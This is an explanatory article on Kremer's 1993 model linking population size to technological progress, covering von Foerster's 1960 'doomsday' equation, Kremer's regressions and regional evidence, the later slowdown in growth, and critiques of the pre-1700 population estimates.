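# Kremer's finding that historical population growth rates rose with population size

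## The idea before 1993 and the model Kremer built

Over most of human history, the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in proportion to its size. Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), traced this pattern through estimates that reach back a million years and gave an economic explanation for it. In his model, more people make more inventions, and better technology feeds more people, who then invent more. The pattern broke down in the second half of the twentieth century, when growth rates stopped rising. Economists still apply the model to growth over very long periods, and forecasters have used it to ask whether artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow explosively.

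### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A population's level is the number of people alive, and its growth rate is the percentage by which that number rises in a year. A village of 100 that gains two people and a city of a million that gains 20,000 both grow by 2 per cent, though the city adds ten thousand times as many people. In Kremer's data, 425 million people were alive in 1500, and the population grew by about 0.25 per cent a year over the following century. In 1960 there were 3 billion people, and the population grew by about 2 per cent a year over the next decade. The population was seven times larger than in 1500, and its growth rate was eight times higher. Not every pair of dates fits this pattern (the data show no growth between 1600 and 1650), but the growth rate trends upward over the long run.

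Growth at a constant rate is exponential. A population growing at 1 per cent a year doubles about every 70 years. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to population size, a population of 100 that starts out growing at 1 per cent a year will grow at 2 per cent when it reaches 200 and 4 per cent when it reaches 400. The first doubling takes 50 years, because the rate rises throughout, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

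| Years elapsed | Population, rate proportional to size | Its growth rate | Population at a constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 50 | 200 | 2% | 165 |
| 75 | 400 | 4% | 212 |
| 87.5 | 800 | 8% | 240 |
| 93.75 | 1,600 | 16% | 255 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 272 |

The intervals of 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on never add up to more than 100 years, so the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. This is hyperbolic growth. "Superexponential" is a broader term for any growth whose rate rises with the level, whether or not the two are proportional.

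Actual doubling times in the modern era shortened in much this way. According to the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) in *News just in*, the world's population took more than 300 years to double to 1 billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach 2 billion in 1926, and 48 years to reach 4 billion in 1974.

### The doomsday paper of 1960

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population. Their *Science* paper, *Doomsday*, started from the usual treatment of animal populations, in which the growth rate falls, rather than rises, as the population grows. As fruit flies fill a milk bottle, they compete for food and room, so they multiply more slowly and their number levels off along an S-shaped curve that demographers call logistic.

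People, the three engineers suggested, may be different because they communicate. Creatures that cannot do so play a game of all against all, in which one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player with nature as its opponent. A larger coalition might be a more effective one, and then the growth rate would rise with numbers. They put this forward tentatively, and turned it into an equation by letting the growth rate vary with some power of the population N:

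growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

Solving that equation gives N = K/τ^k, where τ (tau) is the number of years left until the date at which N becomes infinite. The data had to supply K, k and the date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, threw out those that seemed merely to copy one another, and fitted the curve by least squares, the standard method of making the squared misses as small as possible. They obtained

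N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

with a typical miss of about 7 per cent. The exponent of 0.99, give or take 0.009, is the important number. It means that the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to population. They had not built this into the equation, which would have accepted a much weaker dependence; it came out of the fit.

The formula also implies that the doubling time at any moment is about half the time remaining until the final date. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted that date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the curve gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 that Kremer later used. It also puts a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years in the past, well before the universe existed.

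The date came out as 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The decimal falls in the middle of November, but the margin spans eleven years, so nobody could have meant the exact day seriously. According to a *Science* news report that Slashdot reposted in *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked for a suitable date near the centre of the range and found a Friday the thirteenth. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Alice Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was also von Foerster's birthday. The 5.5-year margin measures only how tightly past data fix the date, assuming the formula continues to hold.

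On that point the demographers of the time had an easy objection: a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy lasts. By the formula, the doubling time shrinks to nine months about a year and a half before the end, at some 120 billion people, so the curve had to fail before its own doomsday. (When the day came, the world held a little over 8 billion.)

Readers have puzzled ever since over how much of the paper was a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), who went through von Foerster's papers, notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. The article's best-known line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death"; MacEachern found that in an earlier plan they were to "choke". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe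 the population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. Luis Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and gives much the same account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. He says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate from an unchanging model, and to press people to act on population growth before natural limits did. The article does end with a practical proposal, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children.

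None of this affects how well the equation fit the data, which is separate from the prediction. But the engineers did not explain why the growth rate should rise with population size. They suggested "coalitions" without specifying what people in a coalition produce or how that leads to more surviving children. Kremer remarked that they "do not build an explicit economic model" and had simply posited an equation that described the data well.

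### The ideas Kremer joined

Kremer built his explanation from ideas that other economists had already developed. The oldest comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that the food supply limits population. Kremer's version assumes that births and deaths balance at some level of income per person. When income is above that level, the population grows. Because the amount of land is fixed, each additional worker adds less output than the last, so income per person falls back. When income is below that level, the population shrinks and income recovers. Under this Malthusian assumption, better technology eventually leads to a larger population but not to higher income per person. The balancing income can be above bare physical subsistence, and it can differ between countries.

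A second part concerns ideas, which economists call nonrival because many people can use the same one at once. Two farmers cannot use the same plough at the same time, but both can use the idea of a plough. Kenneth Arrow in 1962 and Paul Romer in 1990 showed that inventing something therefore costs the same whether ten people or ten million will use it, so an invention is worth more to the world when there are more people to use it.

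Kremer took from Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon the view that a larger population contains more potential inventors. If one person in a million has a useful idea in a given year, two million people will have two ideas, and thanks to nonrivalry everyone can use both. Economists call the prediction that technology changes faster in a larger population a scale effect. In a footnote, Kremer also credits this reasoning to Ted Baxter, a character in the *Mary Tyler Moore Show*, who planned to have six children in the hope that one of them would solve the world's population problem. By Kremer's account, Kuznets also argued in *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960) that each person becomes more inventive in a larger population, because there is more intellectual contact and more room to specialise. Kuznets pointed to the concentration of innovation in cities. However, more researchers may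 also duplicate one another's work. Kremer's simple model leaves out both effects and treats each person's chance of inventing something as independent of population size.

The closest earlier model was one Ronald Lee published in 1988. In Lee's model, as in Kremer's, technology limits population, population drives technology, and growth accelerates. But Lee took the effect of population on technology from Ester Boserup, who had argued in 1965 that people adopt new methods out of need, once their numbers outgrow what the old methods can feed. Kremer assumed instead that a larger population produces more inventions because it has more potential inventors, and that a well-fed person is as likely to invent something as a hungry one.

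Kremer objects to the Boserup mechanism because incomes and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history. If need drove innovation, rising incomes should have slowed it. The objection is fair, but his own simple model cannot produce rising incomes either, because it assumes constant income. Incomes rise only in an extended version, in which population takes time to catch up with technology.

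### The simple model, step by step

Let Y be total output, A the level of technology, p the population and T the amount of land. Kremer writes

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

where α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to more workers. Land does not change, so he sets T to 1 and it drops out, leaving Y = A p^α. Dividing by the number of people gives income per person:

y = A · p^(α−1)

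Since α − 1 is negative, income falls as population rises, unless technology improves.

Now the Malthusian assumption comes in. Population adjusts until y equals its balancing level, ȳ. In the simple model it does so at once. Putting ȳ in place of y and solving for p gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population is thus proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and technology alone determines how many people can live. Suppose land's share, 1−α, is one-third, a figure Kremer calls generous. The exponent is then 3, so a 10 per cent improvement in technology lets the population grow by about 33 per cent before income falls back to its original level.

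Because p moves as a fixed power of A, the two growth rates move in a fixed ratio:

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

The remaining piece is technology. Each person contributes g to its growth rate, where g stands for research productivity, so that p people together give

growth rate of A = g · p

This line assumes that each person's chance of inventing something is constant, and that new ideas build on old ones, so that a given number of inventors raises technology by the same percentage whether its level is high or low. Kremer also considers the case where each invention adds a fixed absolute amount instead. The growth rate of population then rises with p^α, roughly the two-thirds power of p, instead of with p itself, so growth still accelerates but less steeply.

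Substituting the technology equation into the one before it yields the result:

growth rate of p = g · p / (1 − α)

Write c for g/(1−α), and the growth rate is simply c times p. The yearly increase in people is then c · p², and the equation has an exact solution. The quantity 1/p falls by the same amount, c, every year, so 1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − c · t, where p₀ is the population at the start. Turning this upside down gives

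p(t) = p₀ / (1 − c · p₀ · t)

The denominator reaches zero, and the population becomes infinite, when t = 1/(c · p₀). Since c · p₀ is the initial growth rate, a population that starts out growing at 1 per cent a year becomes infinite after 100 years, as in the table above.

This is the doomsday curve again. If T₀ is the date at which population becomes infinite, the solution is p = (1/c)/(T₀ − t), which is the 1960 formula with its exponent of 0.99 rounded up to 1 and K equal to 1/c. In economic terms, the engineers' K implies that each additional billion people raised the world's annual growth rate by roughly half a percentage point, and Kremer's own regressions gave a similar figure.

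Like von Foerster, Kremer did not take the infinity literally. It depends on population responding immediately to technology, and people cannot multiply at unlimited speed. He regarded the single equation as an approximation that works while technology changes slowly and fails when it changes quickly.

### Why steady progress would not be enough

The Malthusian assumption alone does not make population growth accelerate. If technology improved by a constant 0.1 per cent a year, whatever the number of people, then with α at two-thirds, population would grow by 0.3 per cent a year and double about every 230 years, indefinitely. This growth is exponential, and its rate does not depend on the size of the population. So if technology limited population through most of history, a rising population growth rate means that technological progress was speeding up. Kremer explains this acceleration by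 the scale effect, though technology might have accelerated for reasons unrelated to the number of people.

An obvious objection is that China and India were long both populous and poor, and did not lead the world in invention. Crowding can make people poorer, and poorer people may be less likely to invent anything. Kremer grants this but calculates that, if land's share of output is one-third, extra people would slow technological progress only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. Even then, the model's long-run prediction would hold. A baby boom without better technology lowers income, but in the model population grows because technology has improved, and income stays the same. Each person therefore remains as inventive as before while the number of people rises.

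The model also does not imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones. Ideas cross borders, and as long as they eventually do, the relevant population is that of the whole area they reach. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was far richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people. Belgium had the skills and institutions to use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere. Comparing countries in contact with each other therefore cannot test the scale effect, so Kremer worked mainly with figures for the world as a whole. The prediction that more people means faster progress applies to separate regions only if no ideas pass between them, as happened when rising seas cut off Australia and the Americas from the Old World at the end of the last ice age.

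## What Kremer found in the population record in 1993

To test the model on the whole world, Kremer compiled 38 estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, giving 37 intervals. The figures before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, those from 10,000 BC to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and most of the later ones from the United Nations. The series starts with *Homo erectus* because the model should apply to a species that invented tools. The estimates are based mainly on archaeology and anthropology before 200 BC, and on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses from then on.

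Kremer compared the average annual growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. His null hypothesis is that technology improved at a steady pace regardless of population. A line through the 37 points would then be flat and above zero. His own model implies a line that starts at zero and slopes upwards.

### The regression

On the fitted line, annual growth rises by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. The slope is about twenty times its standard error, which is strong evidence against a slope of zero. The intercept is −0.002 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The line accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92).

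The table gives a selection of the data. Its last column is calculated from Kremer's figures as the population in billions times 0.524, without the intercept.

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth to the next estimate (%) | Growth on the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 0.00007 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.026 |
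| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| 600 | 200 | 0.048 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1600 | 545 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The slope stays close to a half in most variants Kremer tried. It is 0.537 when he drops the data from before 200 BC. He also gave long intervals more weight, because growth averaged over a thousand years is less noisy than growth over a decade. With this weighting, the slope is 0.504 for the full sample and 0.548 after 200 BC. Deevey's own series gives 0.522 and one by Colin Clark gives 0.497. John Durand's gives 0.816, but from only five intervals.

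With evenly spaced intervals, ten of 200 years and one of 190, the slope is 1.11. Kremer expected a higher slope here because, under the model, growth speeds up during each interval, and it speeds up more over longer ones. The estimate also depends heavily on the last interval, 1800 to 1990. By the figures in his table, population grew 0.94 per cent a year in that interval and no more than 0.25 per cent a year in any of the other ten.

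Europe, China and India, taken separately from 200 BC to 1975, also grew faster when they had more people. The slope of growth rate against population, per billion people, is 1.55 for Europe, 1.21 for China and 4.08 for India, and R² ranges from 0.30 for China to 0.78 for India. Slopes steeper than the world's make sense if each region also used outsiders' inventions, but then the three regions are not independent tests of the model.

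### Errors, trends and breaks

Much of the early data is guesswork, but random errors would tend to hide the pattern. Kremer's table has 265 million people in 1000 and 320 million in 1100, which implies growth of 0.19 per cent a year. If his sources had put the first figure too low, at 240 million, growth would appear to be 0.29 per cent. An undercount therefore pairs a low population with high growth, the reverse of what the model predicts. Systematic errors would be a more serious problem, for example if the people who compiled the estimates had a theory of population growth in mind. As far as Kremer could tell, McEvedy and Jones thought population rose after a great invention and then levelled off, which differs from his model.

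Two series that both trend upwards can match closely even if they are unrelated. A standard check is whether the deviations from the fitted line keep returning to zero. They do, though the test only just passes at the 1 per cent level (a statistic of −4.25, where −4.23 was needed). The calendar year by itself explains almost nothing, because growth rates rose faster and faster over time. An exponential function of the year does better, and for some choices of its rate, population adds no explanatory power. Kremer's answer is that few economic variables grew exponentially over the whole period. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about plausible causes, which the regression cannot settle.

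He also looked for dates at which the relationship changed. Without weights, growth before 200 BC appears somewhat higher than the later line would predict. Kremer suggests that early people were still settling new land and evolving biologically, or that the break is due to chance. The break also falls where the evidence changes from archaeology to historical records. A second break appears at 1800 if the sample stops in 1960. He thinks it plausible that people became more inventive around then, or that a group of related inventions arrived together. The weighted regression on the full sample shows neither break.

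Kremer argues that the relationship does not come only from the industrial era. When he ran the unweighted regression on successively longer stretches of history, population became statistically significant by 4000 BC and stayed so until Rome began to decline. It was significant again in 1000 and 1100, then lost significance with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. After 1500 it was significant except from 1600 to 1650, the period of the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. In the weighted regression, it was significant at every date after 4000 BC.

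### How well the line fits the early record

The line fits the early rows of the table less closely than its R² of 0.92 suggests. For 4000 BC it gives growth of about 0.004 per cent a year, but the recorded rate is 0.07 per cent, about nineteen times as high. By AD 1 the population was 24 times larger but was growing more slowly, at 0.056 per cent a year. Between 4000 BC and AD 600 the population rose from 7 million to 200 million with no lasting rise in its growth rate.

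These errors hardly affect the regression because it measures them in percentage points. The line is off by 0.066 points at 4000 BC and by 0.43 points in 1960, when it is only about a fifth too low. The regression squares each error, so the 1960 error counts more than forty times as much. If observations are weighted by the length of the interval, the 4000 BC error counts more than the 1960 one, and R² falls to 0.62. The slope still barely changes, because populations of 7 million and 50 million are both close to zero on a scale that runs to 4.5 billion and so have little effect on it.

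Another way to see the gap is to start at 4 million people in 10,000 BC and let the population grow as the line dictates. It would take about 47,000 years to reach the 425 million of 1500. The actual population took 11,500. (Both this and the comparison of misses are calculations from Kremer's table.)

Kremer defends the early record by averaging growth over long periods, so that fluctuations cancel out. Population growth was below 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then to AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. So there is good evidence that growth accelerated over the very long run, but the evidence that the growth rate rose in strict proportion to population comes mostly from the last thousand years.

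### Could technology have accelerated without more people?

Kremer also replaced the simple model's technology equation with a more general research equation, which he took from a 1992 manuscript by the economist Charles Jones:

yearly increase in A = g · p^ψ · A^φ

The exponent ψ (psi) sets how strongly the output of new ideas depends on population. It is above 1 if people are more inventive in larger groups and below 1 if they mostly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the output of new ideas depends on existing technology. The simple model is the case where both exponents equal 1.

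Dividing by A turns the increase into a growth rate, g · p^ψ · A^(φ−1). As in the simple model, A equals ȳ · p^(1−α), and population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Substituting for A gives

growth rate of p ∝ p^(ψ − (1−α)(1−φ))

Strict proportionality requires this combined exponent to equal 1. Kremer's four estimates range from 0.91 to 1.43, and differ in weighting and in whether the data stop in 1960. He advises taking them "with a grain of salt", since quite different exponents fit the data almost equally well.

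The population record can determine only the combined exponent, not ψ and φ separately, so a rival explanation is possible. If α is two-thirds, φ is 4, and ψ is zero, meaning the number of people has no effect on invention, the combined exponent is 0 − ⅓ × (1 − 4), which is again 1. Existing technology would speed up further invention, population would grow only in response, and the historical curve would look the same.

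Kremer rules this out with modern data. If φ were 4, each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose nowhere near eightfold. Any φ above 1 makes growth accelerate at an increasing pace. The growth rate of income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year over the nineteenth century, and it did not rise by more than another 1.5 points in the twentieth. He concludes that φ is at most 1. For the combined exponent to be near 1, ψ must then be about 1 or higher, which means that the output of ideas rises at least in proportion to population.

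To determine both φ and ψ, Kremer also assumed that in the modern economy technology grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent. That gives φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. All of this assumes that φ was the same in the Stone Age as after 1945. Kremer admits that world population figures cannot rule out a φ that was about 4 until recently and then fell below 1. He finds this implausible because systematic science should have made one discovery more likely to lead to another.

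### Regions cut off by rising seas

One way around this difficulty is to compare regions that had little contact with each other. If technology accelerated by itself, it should have done so equally in large and small regions, whereas if it depended on the number of people, it should have advanced faster in large ones. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumed that these regions all began with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, so larger regions started with more people.

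In 1500, just after Columbus, the ranking of five regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars, and then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower, fire-making and stone tools with handles, all of which mainland Australians had. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 24 for four regions and 1 in 120 for five.

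| Region | Land (thousand km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83,980 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38,430 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7,690 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.68 | 0 | none given |

The predictions come from applying the simple model to each region separately, with a starting density of 0.031 people per square kilometre and a slope chosen to fit the Old World. The model correctly implies that extra land raises density little among small regions and a great deal among large ones. Australia has over a hundred times Tasmania's land and a similar density, while the Old World has eleven times Australia's land and more than 150 times its density. The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. McEvedy and Jones's figure for the Americas is at the low end of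 published estimates, and a higher one would widen the gap.

A bigger problem is that the Old World needs a slope of 3.35 percentage points per billion people, about six times the regression's 0.524. The result is also extremely sensitive to the slope, because 1500 is close to the date at which the formula makes population infinite. With a slope 1 per cent higher, the predicted Old World population becomes infinite in the middle of the fifteenth century, while a slope 1 per cent lower reduces the predicted density in 1500 from 4.85 to about 1.9. Kremer calls his assumptions "heroic" and notes how much depends on the population in 10,000 BC. If that population was 10 million instead of 4 million, and the world is treated as a single region, the required slope falls to 0.85. If it was 10 million and sub-Saharan Africa is treated as separate from the Old World, predicted density in the Americas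 rises to about 0.2.

The ranking is therefore better evidence than the densities, and it counts against the theory that technology accelerated everywhere at the same pace. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from that of anything else that varies with the size of a landmass. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, draw on Jared Diamond's argument that the start of farming depended on climate, on the size and orientation of the continents, and on which wild plants and animals people could domesticate. Eurasia could have led for those reasons even if the size of its population had no effect on invention.

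Kline and Boyd (2010) used a larger sample in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*. They compared the fishing gear of ten island groups around the time of early European contact and found simpler equipment where populations were smaller. In reply, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one other explanation, such as the risk of food running out. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, found an effect of population. Neither allowed for the fact that larger societies have more specialists, who may account for the more complicated tools.

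Vaesen and colleagues also dispute that the Tasmanians lost complex skills. The only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up is the bone point, which is easier to make than the canoes and woven baskets they kept making. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the negative studies used census counts for groups in close contact with their neighbours, and that the relevant number is how many people share information. Few places were as isolated as the regions Kremer compared, and the dispute over toolkits remains unresolved.

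### Testing the Malthusian half

All these tests concern the effect of population on technology. Kremer assumed that technology in turn limited population and left income per person unchanged. Ashraf and Galor point this out and test the assumption across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If Malthus was right, places with better land or more advanced technology should have had more people per square kilometre, but those people should have been no richer.

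Technology in the distant past is hard to measure, so they used the number of years since a country's inhabitants had taken up farming as a proxy. Places with a longer history of farming also tended to have more advanced transport and communications technology. Among 147 countries in 1500, a 1 per cent longer history of farming was associated with a 1.09 per cent higher population density, after allowing for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. Because some unknown advantage might have produced both early farming and dense settlement, they repeated the estimate using only the differences in farming history predicted by the number of domesticable wild species. The estimated effect rose to 2.08 per cent in the 96 countries with the necessary data.

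Income figures for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. In those countries, a 1 per cent longer history of farming raised density by 1.34 per cent and income per person by 0.16 per cent, though the income effect is not statistically different from zero. With so few countries, a small effect on income could easily go undetected. But even the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval for income, about 0.43 per cent, is less than a third of the estimated effect on density. Better land also raised density more than income, by 0.58 per cent compared with 0.04 per cent.

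The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he had filled gaps by assuming that everyone before industrialization was about equally poor, the test would be circular. To check for this, Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries with identical income figures, and the effects on income remained small. Their population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which also supplied most of Kremer's, so any systematic error in it would affect both studies.

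## The slowdown after the 1960s and the doubts about the record before 1700

Kremer's data end in 1990, about a quarter of a century after population growth began to slow. The growth rate peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in 1963 and was below 1 per cent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026). The United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) give a population of 8.30 billion in July 2026 and growth of 0.83 per cent over the year. Kremer's line relating growth to population gives about 4.3 per cent for a population of that size.

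The table below uses Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and the UN estimate for 2025. The formula column is calculated from the 1960 equation, and the line column from Kremer's slope of 0.524.

| Mid-year | Population (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) | Annual growth to the next date (%) | Growth on Kremer's line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.81 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.94 |
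| 1980 | 4.45 | 4.01 | 1.81 | 2.33 |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 1.24 | 2.79 |
| 2025 | 8.23 | 131 | 0.84 (to 2026) | 4.31 |

For three decades, until the 1990s, the world had more people than the doomsday formula predicted. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also dates the formula's failure to the 1990s. By then the growth rate had been below Kremer's line for about twenty years. Shendruk calculates that, under the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. At the 2026 growth rate, it would take more than 80 years to double.

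On 13 November 2026, the date on which the formula gives an infinite population, the actual population was about 8.33 billion. It was still growing by nearly 70 million people a year, about as many as in the 1960s, but the growth rate was much lower because the population was more than twice as large.

### How rising income ends the acceleration

Kremer had an explanation for the slowdown. In the extended version of his model, population adjusts to new technology at a limited speed, n(y), which depends on income per person, y. Very poor populations shrink. As income rises, population growth speeds up until income reaches a level he calls y*, and beyond that point it slows down. Income itself then changes according to

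growth rate of y = growth rate of A − (1−α) · n(y)

Suppose again that land's share, 1−α, is one-third. If technology improves by 0.1 per cent a year, population has to grow by 0.3 per cent to keep income constant. A larger population produces more inventions, and once technology improves by 0.2 per cent a year, population has to grow by 0.6 per cent. But population grows that fast only if people are somewhat better off, so income rises slowly along with population.

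Population growth cannot offset technological progress indefinitely, because population can grow only so fast. If its maximum growth rate is 2 per cent a year, it can offset technological progress of only about 0.67 per cent a year. When technology improves by 1 per cent a year, income rises by a third of a per cent a year even with population growing at its maximum rate. The technological progress that had sped up population growth therefore eventually raises income past y*, the level above which population growth starts to fall, and income then rises faster still.

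This final stage is the demographic transition, the shift from high to low death and birth rates. Kremer cites several reasons why richer people have fewer children. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, particularly when women's wages rise relative to men's. People with more education also tend to have smaller families. *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary of the UN's 2024 projections by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports that the average woman had 3.3 children in 1990 and now has 2.3. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

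Because of the scale effect, technology can keep accelerating for a time after population growth stops accelerating, as long as the number of people is still rising. Once population levels off, technological growth depends on φ, the exponent for how strongly new ideas depend on existing technology. If φ is 1, technology keeps improving at a constant rate. If φ is below 1, as Kremer's estimate of 2/5 implies, technological growth eventually fades unless the population starts growing again.

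Kremer's explanation of the slowdown is coherent, but he did not predict it. He wrote after it had begun, took the rise and fall of n(y) from existing research on fertility, and left it to others to model the transition quantitatively. His regression line reaches 2 per cent annual growth at 3.8 billion people, close to the population of 1970, when growth had just begun to slow. This match is only weak support for the model, because growth rates from that period largely determined the slope of the line.

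He also could not show a clear statistical break. He used a Chow test, which checks whether separate lines before and after a given date fit significantly better than a single line. The test found a break at 1970 in the unweighted regression but little evidence of one in the weighted regression. Only two of his observations came after that date. He argued that the slowdown nevertheless differed in kind from earlier dips because it was caused by rising income rather than war, epidemics or tyranny. Later data confirm the break. The line is never off by much more than half a percentage point in Kremer's own data, but it is about 3.5 points too high in 2025.

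It is less certain that income was the cause. In a model that the economists Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000, a larger population also speeds up technological progress, but birth rates fall because of education. Educated people cope better with new methods, so rapid technological change makes schooling more valuable, and parents have fewer children and invest more in each one. At first, higher incomes also let families afford more children, so population growth rises before it falls. The two models differ for a rich society whose technology has stopped improving. Kremer's implies low birth rates there, while in Galor and Weil's, parents would have little reason to have fewer children and educate them more. Galor has since argued against the income explanation on the ground that birth rates in several western European countries began to fall at about the same time, in the 1870s,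 although their incomes differed considerably.

### Where the early figures come from

The evidence for the distant past is much weaker. For the years before 10,000 BC, Kremer relied on figures from Deevey, and the economist Robin Hanson has complained that Deevey gave no sources for them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

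McEvedy and Jones admitted in their atlas that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, and that they had nothing to calculate from for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they published figures for both anyway. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane collected these admissions and examined the atlas's methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He concludes that most of its country figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones assumed the same growth between AD 1 and 1000 for 35 per cent of countries, and they gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900.

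Guesses may be too high for some countries and too low for others, so some errors cancel out in a world total. But McEvedy and Jones also adjusted the total. They defended their figure for AD 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" that they thought best described human population growth. Guinnane considers it circular to use such figures to study growth.

Kremer's evidence that growth accelerated before industrialisation depends heavily on the estimate of 170 million people in AD 1. With that estimate, growth rises from 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.073 per cent from then until 1600. John Durand's estimates, which Kremer reprints in his appendix, put the population in AD 1 at 300 million, the midpoint of a range. If only that figure is changed, the rates become 0.043 per cent before AD 1 and 0.037 per cent after it, and the acceleration disappears.

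McEvedy and Jones drew on earlier work by Durand and Clark, and made their world totals broadly agree with previous estimates. The slopes Kremer obtained from Durand's and Clark's series therefore support his result less strongly than they appear to.

McEvedy and Jones's estimates also pose a problem for the Malthusian half of the theory. Where they had no counts, they often judged how many people an economy of a given kind could support, so those figures will show denser settlement where farming was better, whether or not it really was denser. This weakens the cross-country test by Ashraf and Galor, who used the same atlas. Ashraf and Galor also divided the atlas's regional totals among modern countries by assuming equal density throughout each region. According to Guinnane, three-quarters of their countries in the western hemisphere came from such divisions, so their sample has far fewer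 independent observations than countries.

### A long acceleration or a single step

Even if the figures were accurate, they might not show a steady acceleration. Garfinkel took the data from 10,000 BC onwards and estimated the exponent b in

growth rate of population = a · p^b

If growth is exponential, b is 0; if the growth rate is strictly proportional to population, as in Kremer's model, b is 1. Using data up to 1700, he estimated that b was between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. The estimate was not statistically significantly above 0 until he included data from about 1750, though it was significantly below 1.

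Giving more weight to longer intervals, as Kremer did, made b significantly positive for most of the period. But this result depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without that interval, b again became significant only around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel also pointed out that a positive b does not require gradual acceleration. If population had not grown before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2 per cent a year, the same regression would give a positive b.

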